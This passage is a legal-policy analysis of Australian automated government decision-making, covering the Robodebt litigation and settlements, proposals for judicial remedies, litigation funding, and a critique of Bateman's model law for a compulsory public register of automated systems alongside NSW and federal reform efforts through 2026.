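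A class action, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth*, covered everyone else. The government announced in May 2020 that it would refund debts based on averaging, and settled the case that November for a further $112 million, including legal costs. Justice Murphy approved the settlement in June 2021. He put the unlawful debts at about $1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people, more than the 373,000 Bateman and Powles had counted a month earlier. Fraser and Stardust (2025), in *Retrofitters, pragmatists and activists*, report that the government agreed to repay more than $751 million and withdraw more than $1 billion in uncollected debts.

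A royal commission then uncovered evidence about what officials had known, and members of the class appealed against the settlement. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another $475 million in compensation, subject to the court's approval.

The royal commission made 57 recommendations in 2023, and the government has implemented or agreed in principle to 56 of them, according to AUSPUBLAW's *Regulating Automated Government Decision-Making* (2025). Still, in August 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported a similar failure at the employment department, which had unlawfully ended the income support of 964 jobseekers through an incorrectly coded system.

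### Why one order does not repair a system

If a court had only quashed Amato's debt, every other debt Centrelink had raised would have remained. A reasoned judgment would have helped the other people with debts, because Centrelink would have had to follow the court's reading of the statute. But the parties agreed to the orders in Amato and the class action settled, and Fraser and Stardust point out that the settlement produced no binding law. An agency that expects to lose can also drop each debt when the person sues over it, as Centrelink did with Masterton.

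Bateman has written less about remedies than about legality. The abstract of his 2020 article mentions no remedies. The *Legal Audit* compares what tribunals, the Ombudsman and the courts achieved against robodebt, and the response to the Human Rights Commission defends the orders available under section 75(v). None of this is a proposal for how a court should deal with hundreds of thousands of unlawful decisions at once.

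Sales thinks that judges can do much of the work of adapting judicial review to automated decisions without new legislation. He would attribute a system's output to the authority that chose to use it, so that "the will of the computer is the will of the authority". If the authority cannot explain how its system works, he suggests that a court may have to presume the decision unlawful and send it back to a human official. Signs of a wider fault could shift the burden of explanation to the authority, since it holds the information. He would also have courts group similar claims or pick test cases, hear more expert evidence, and extend the usual three-month time limit when a claimant could not have discovered the problem sooner.

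These proposals concern English procedure, and an Australian judge would have to fit them within different statutes. The ADJR Act, for instance, normally gives an applicant only 28 days to apply, although a court can extend that. Sales is wary of asking English judges whether a whole system carries an unacceptable risk of unfairness, because he thinks this could draw them into statistical exercises they are poorly equipped for.

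Bateman's most debatable suggestion is that courts may need to be creative with their final orders, so that an authority has time to fix an expensive and generally effective system instead of having to scrap it. This makes sense for a program that is right in nearly every case but mishandles one unusual group. But Robodebt's method was itself at fault, and extra time would have meant more unlawful debts. A judge would need to know which kind of fault a system had before giving the agency time to fix it, and the agency would hold most of the evidence.

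### Finding someone to sue, and someone to pay for it

All of this depends on somebody bringing a case. Fraser and Stardust interviewed 20 Australian litigators, academics and policy advocates about using the courts to challenge automated decisions. They recruited the interviewees through their own networks and referrals, so the interviews are better evidence of how such cases work than of what the profession thinks.

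Min Guo, a barrister for the robodebt claimants, described the work as "retrofitting" old causes of action to new problems. Litigators told Fraser and Stardust that they look for claims that pay damages, such as negligence or unjust enrichment, because commercial funders need a return. Judicial review is unattractive to funders because winning usually brings no money. The claim most likely to attract a funder may therefore not settle whether the software was lawful.

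Settlement creates a similar conflict. Bennett Moses observed that a defendant can always offer to settle, and a client with a debt to clear will often accept. Terry Carney, a former tribunal member, said that powerful defendants sometimes settle cases one by one to avoid a judgment, and that this was one reason effective litigation over robodebt took so long.

Fraser and Stardust credit the threat of liability under several causes of action with finally making the government act. Judging by the order of events, Masterton and Amato deserve more of the credit. The government sought the Solicitor-General's opinion while individual challenges were under way. The decisive advice, that averaging could not support the debts, came in September 2019, two months before the class action began. The class action got people compensation, which judicial review could not have done.

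Costs were the obstacle most of the litigators raised. A losing party in Australia usually pays the winner's costs, and in a class action the lead plaintiff alone carries that risk, while everyone in the class shares the proceeds. Several interviewees wanted courts to be able to limit or remove the risk in public interest cases, as English courts can. They also wanted agencies to disclose more about the systems they use.

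## Would a compulsory public register make government algorithms accountable?

Bateman's model law would require public bodies to list their automated decision systems on a public register before using them. Decisions made using an unlisted system would have no legal force. Litigators who want agencies to disclose more about their software could cite this draft statute.

### The register, article by article

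Under Article 1's definitions, nearly everyone who holds public power has to register. An "agency" can be a department, a court, a tribunal or a single office-holder. The duty also covers "organisations", meaning private people and companies that exercise legal authority for a public purpose, so a contractor that decided benefit claims would have to list its software.

Article 2 requires a separate entry for each system, covering five matters. An agency might complete one like this for the invented benefit:

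| Required matter | Entry for the invented system |
|---|---|
| Legal authority | Section 12 of the Income Supplement Act, which requires the agency to pay eligible applicants |
| Responsible person | Dana Reid, Director of Claims |
| Technical specifications | Objective: to decide claims. Data: birth dates from application forms, income from agency records, criminal history from a police database of charges and convictions. Evaluation: staff re-decide 500 claims a month and compare results. Monitoring: a yearly check of the code against the Act |
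| Simplified description | The program checks your age, income and criminal record. It pays you if you pass all three checks and refuses you if you fail one |
| Effect on legal rights | The program grants or refuses a payment that the Act guarantees to eligible people |

The draft lists objectives, data, evaluation and monitoring as parts of the technical specifications, but not source code or the rules that a program applies. The list is open-ended, so an applicant could argue that these also belong in the entry, but an agency would probably resist. Even so, the description of the data would show the 25-year-old woman with a pending driving charge that the program draws on a database of charges as well as convictions, and she could guess why it had refused her.

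Article 3 gives everyone an enforceable right to search the register online or at a public computer terminal. Entries must appear in full, with no exception for trade secrets. A limited exception covers the armed forces, national security and public security, which includes police work. Agencies must still register these systems, but the registration authority can withhold the responsible person's name, the specifications and the simplified description if it decides in writing that publishing the entry would seriously harm the national interest. The public would still see the legal authority for the system, its effect on rights and the decision to withhold the rest.

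Article 4 requires any body that "proposes" to exercise public authority through a system to register it, so registration must come before use. Article 6 makes the registration authority independent of political direction and protects its officers from dismissal except for proven misbehaviour, incapacity or legal wrongdoing. However, the draft gives the authority no express power to check whether entries are accurate or to look for unregistered systems. Enforcement therefore depends mostly on Article 5 and on people who go to court.

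### How Article 5 helps an applicant

Statutes often impose a duty on officials without specifying what happens to a decision when they breach it. In *Project Blue Sky v Australian Broadcasting Authority* (1998), the High Court held that this depends on what Parliament intended, and that a broadcasting standard was valid even though the Authority had breached its Act in making it. Article 5 specifies the consequence, making any attempt to exercise legal authority through an unregistered system "of no legal force or effect".

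An applicant would have to prove that a program exercised the power and was not on the register. She would not need to know whether the program followed written rules or learned patterns, or to find a mistake in how it reached the decision. She should also avoid the problem that defeated the visa applicant in *Hossain*, since Article 5 applies whether or not registration would have changed the result.

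She would still need to know that a program was involved. If she searches the register and finds nothing, either a person decided her claim or the agency failed to register its software, and she can't tell which. Article 5 would work much better if agencies also had to tell people when software has decided their case.

Registration also does not cure any other illegality. If Revenue NSW had registered its first garnishee system, the orders would still have been unlawful, because no authorised official was satisfied of the matters the Fines Act required. The draft is less clear about entries that are wrong or out of date. It allows agencies to amend the register in line with their duty to register, but does not specify whether a system still counts as registered after its code is rewritten.

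### If the agency never registered the benefits program

Suppose the program had already decided 100,000 claims when someone noticed that it was not on the register.

The refusal of the woman's claim would have no legal force, and she would not have to argue about whether a pending charge is a conviction. A court could order the agency to decide her claim again. Someone who earned $50,000, when the limit is $10,000, could get the same order, but the agency would then correctly refuse them again.

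A man who earned $14,000 and received the benefit by mistake was never entitled to it, so he may have had to repay it anyway. A woman who met all three conditions and was rightly paid is a harder case, because Article 5 applies to "any" attempted exercise of authority and so the decision in her favour is void too. Governments can generally recover public money that officials paid without legal authority, under a rule from *Auckland Harbour Board v The King* (1924). She has a good argument that the agency should make the same decision again, because the Act requires it to pay her. But if the benefit were discretionary, she would have no such entitlement and could lose the money through the agency's mistake.

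The draft does not protect people who relied on a favourable decision or limit who can invoke Article 5. An agency that regretted a generous decision could argue that it was void because the agency itself had failed to register the software. It would be better to make unfavourable decisions void and let favourable ones stand unless there was another ground for setting them aside.

The sanction also becomes more severe as a system gets bigger. That gives agencies a strong reason to register, but a government facing 100,000 void decisions might well ask Parliament to validate them retrospectively.

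### A problem with the word "use"

A program that only advises an official may not have to be registered. Bateman's definition of a system includes tools that materially affect a decision, such as an influential risk score. But agencies only have to register systems they propose to "use", and Article 1 defines use as operation "without the direct intervention of a natural person".

The agency would say that the official intervened by reading the score and signing the refusal. The applicant would reply that the scoring program ran by itself and the official intervened only afterwards. The applicant has the better argument, because the words about materially affecting decisions would have almost no effect on the agency's reading. But even on her reading, the draft may not cover a program that needs an official to type something in, like the letter template in *Pintarich*.

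This could exclude some important systems. *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (2026), a policy paper by the independent federal MP Kate Chaney, describes a tool that sets aged care funding. An assessor examines the older person and enters the results, and the program calculates the level of support. Neither the assessor nor a later reviewer can override the program's result. If entering the results counts as direct intervention, Bateman's register would leave out a system in which people have almost no control over the outcome.

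European law has a similar weakness. HSF Kramer's *What is ADM?* (2025) explains that Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions made "without any human intervention". An organisation may therefore try to avoid the article by adding a person. Bateman could close the gap by deleting the definition of "use", but the register would then rely on the undefined word "materially" to exclude trivial tools.

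### What New South Wales found when it asked

The best Australian evidence on how much agencies disclose voluntarily comes from New South Wales, where the Ombudsman commissioned a university team to find out which automated systems public bodies were using or planning. For *Automated Decision-Making in NSW*, Weatherall, Henman and colleagues (2024) surveyed all departments, most agencies and all 128 local councils. They also searched websites, annual reports and procurement data, and interviewed public servants about a few systems.

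The NSW Ombudsman's *A map of automated decision-making in the NSW Public Sector* (2024) lists 275 systems, 198 in state government and 77 in councils. The total includes systems that agencies planned to introduce within three years, so not all of them were in operation. Public bodies had reported 213 systems by the time the Ombudsman's surveys closed in October 2023, but some departments had not replied. The Ombudsman then sent every department the list for its area and asked what was missing, and all of them answered.

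It is also incomplete. Only 35 councils replied, of which 14 reported any systems, and the Ombudsman did not follow up with the rest. Nobody independently checked the agencies' answers. Weatherall and colleagues call the work "a mapping, not a counting", partly because it is often unclear where one system ends and another begins. This ambiguity would be a bigger problem under Bateman's proposed law, which requires an entry for each system and makes legal force depend on that entry.

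The NSW Ombudsman concluded that voluntary reporting would not produce a comprehensive register. Some officials thought that publishing even a system's name could create a cyber security risk, and others worried about unwanted scrutiny. This supports Bateman's case for compulsory registration. But few departments had a unit that knew about all their systems, and some of the software was more than a decade old. Many failures to register would be honest oversights, and Article 5 would void decisions made using those systems, just as it would if an agency had deliberately hidden them.

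Federal agencies also disclose little. At least 23 used automated decision-making, but only four explicitly said so on their websites. The information commissioner's office confirmed these figures in January 2026, according to the Kyabram Free Press' *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care*.

### Would controls inside agencies work better?

Fewer than half of the systems in the New South Wales survey had any legal input at the design stage. Listing the others on a public register would not ensure that they were lawful. Robodebt, for example, continued for years despite public criticism.

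Yee-Fui Ng and Stephen Gray argue for safeguards when a system is designed, when it makes individual decisions, and afterwards. The Attorney-General's Department, which cites them, thinks this could catch faults before they cause serious harm and ease the burden on the people affected. Its options include risk assessments before launch, regular audits, and a power for officials to replace a computer's decision with their own. Agencies could also let software approve claims but send likely refusals to a person, although the department notes that this adds cost and delay where the official has no discretion.

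These controls would help the woman in the example more than a register would. A lawyer who compared the code with the Act could notice the pending charges before the program refused anybody. But internal controls depend on managers acting on what they learn, and outsiders may never find out if they don't. A register could complement the controls by recording who carried out the checks and what they found. Bateman's register entry requires a description of monitoring processes, but not their results.

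Terry Carney, a former tribunal member, has criticised front-end preventive measures as poorly suited to mass decision-making in human services. He also thinks that risk-based frameworks mischaracterise welfare. Registration and pre-launch testing are both front-end measures, so his criticism applies to both Bateman and Ng. It deserves to be taken seriously, partly because a welfare system can look low-risk when each decision involves a few hundred dollars, yet do enormous harm across hundreds of thousands of people. A system can also be lawful at launch and go wrong after an amendment or a change in the data. Carney's criticism is a good reason not to rely on a register alone, but a weaker reason not to have one, because people need to know that a system exists before they can complain about the harm it does.

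Publication also carries risks. The Attorney-General's Department is concerned that fraudsters could tailor their claims to published rules, and that full publication could expose trade secrets or security weaknesses. The fraud concern matters little for the invented benefit, since anyone can read its three conditions in the Act, but it does matter for software that selects claims for investigation. Such software might count as law enforcement under Bateman's exception, but the authority would still have to find serious harm to the national interest, which would be hard to show for one agency's fraud checks.

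### Where Australian reform stands in December 2026

The Robodebt Royal Commission recommended in 2023 that the federal government consider a consistent legal framework for automation. Under that framework, people would have a clear path to review, departmental websites would explain automated decisions in plain language, and independent experts could examine the rules and algorithms. The commission also recommended considering a body to monitor and audit the systems.

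The Attorney-General's Department consulted on a framework for automated government decisions from November 2024 to January 2025. It had found 46 Acts that authorised such decisions, with differing safeguards. One option was regular reporting to a central registry. The federal information commissioner's office went further in *AGD consultation paper use of automated decision making by government*, which recommends considering a common recording standard to support a centralised register.

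The government has not yet introduced its framework. In July 2026 it announced that the Attorney-General would lead the work (Pollock, 2026, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*). Meanwhile, in August, Parliament passed changes that will require people in the National Disability Insurance Scheme to rely on an automated process to determine their entitlements.

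Guidance for new legislation is stricter than many older Acts. According to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Automated decision making* (2025), a statute that authorises automation must nominate a human decision-maker for administrative law purposes. It will usually also require whoever arranges the automation to take reasonable steps to ensure that a person could validly have made the same decisions. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel (2026) adds that Senate committees will ask whether a program would apply fixed criteria to decisions that need individual judgement.

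Chaney introduced the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill on 7 September 2026. It would create a public register under the Commonwealth Ombudsman's oversight and require agencies to tell people when automation determined an outcome. High-risk decisions would need oversight by a human with the power to override the software. The Kyabram Free Press reported that the government was unlikely to support the bill. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a parliamentary tracking page, lists the bill as before parliament and records no formal votes on it.

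The policy paper behind the bill proposes disclosing more technical detail than Bateman's minimum, including a system's weights and pre-launch test results. It would keep exceptions to a minimum but allow some for commercial confidentiality and for rules that people could exploit. Chaney also proposes notifying each person affected, which would fill the main gap in Bateman's scheme. The similarities do not show that Chaney drew on Bateman's work.

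Bateman and Kate Chaney MP differ on enforcement. Chaney wants an independent body, such as the Ombudsman, to make agencies comply. Neither her announcement of the bill, *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), nor the Kyabram report mentions what would happen to a decision by an unregistered system. An ombudsman can look for hidden systems without waiting for a lawsuit, which Bateman's registration authority has no express power to do. But the Commonwealth Ombudsman can currently only recommend changes, whereas a person who proved a breach of Article 5 could have the decision set aside.

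From 10 December 2026, a narrower duty will require organisations and agencies covered by the Privacy Act to say in their privacy policies if they have arranged for a program to make, or substantially help make, decisions that could significantly affect people. *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* (Neely, 2026) describes official guidance that the rule still covers a decision when a human reviews it, so the rule avoids the problem with Bateman's definition of "use". But the disclosures will be spread across separate privacy policies and can describe kinds of decisions in general terms. An agency that leaves one out will breach the Privacy Act, but its decisions will still stand.
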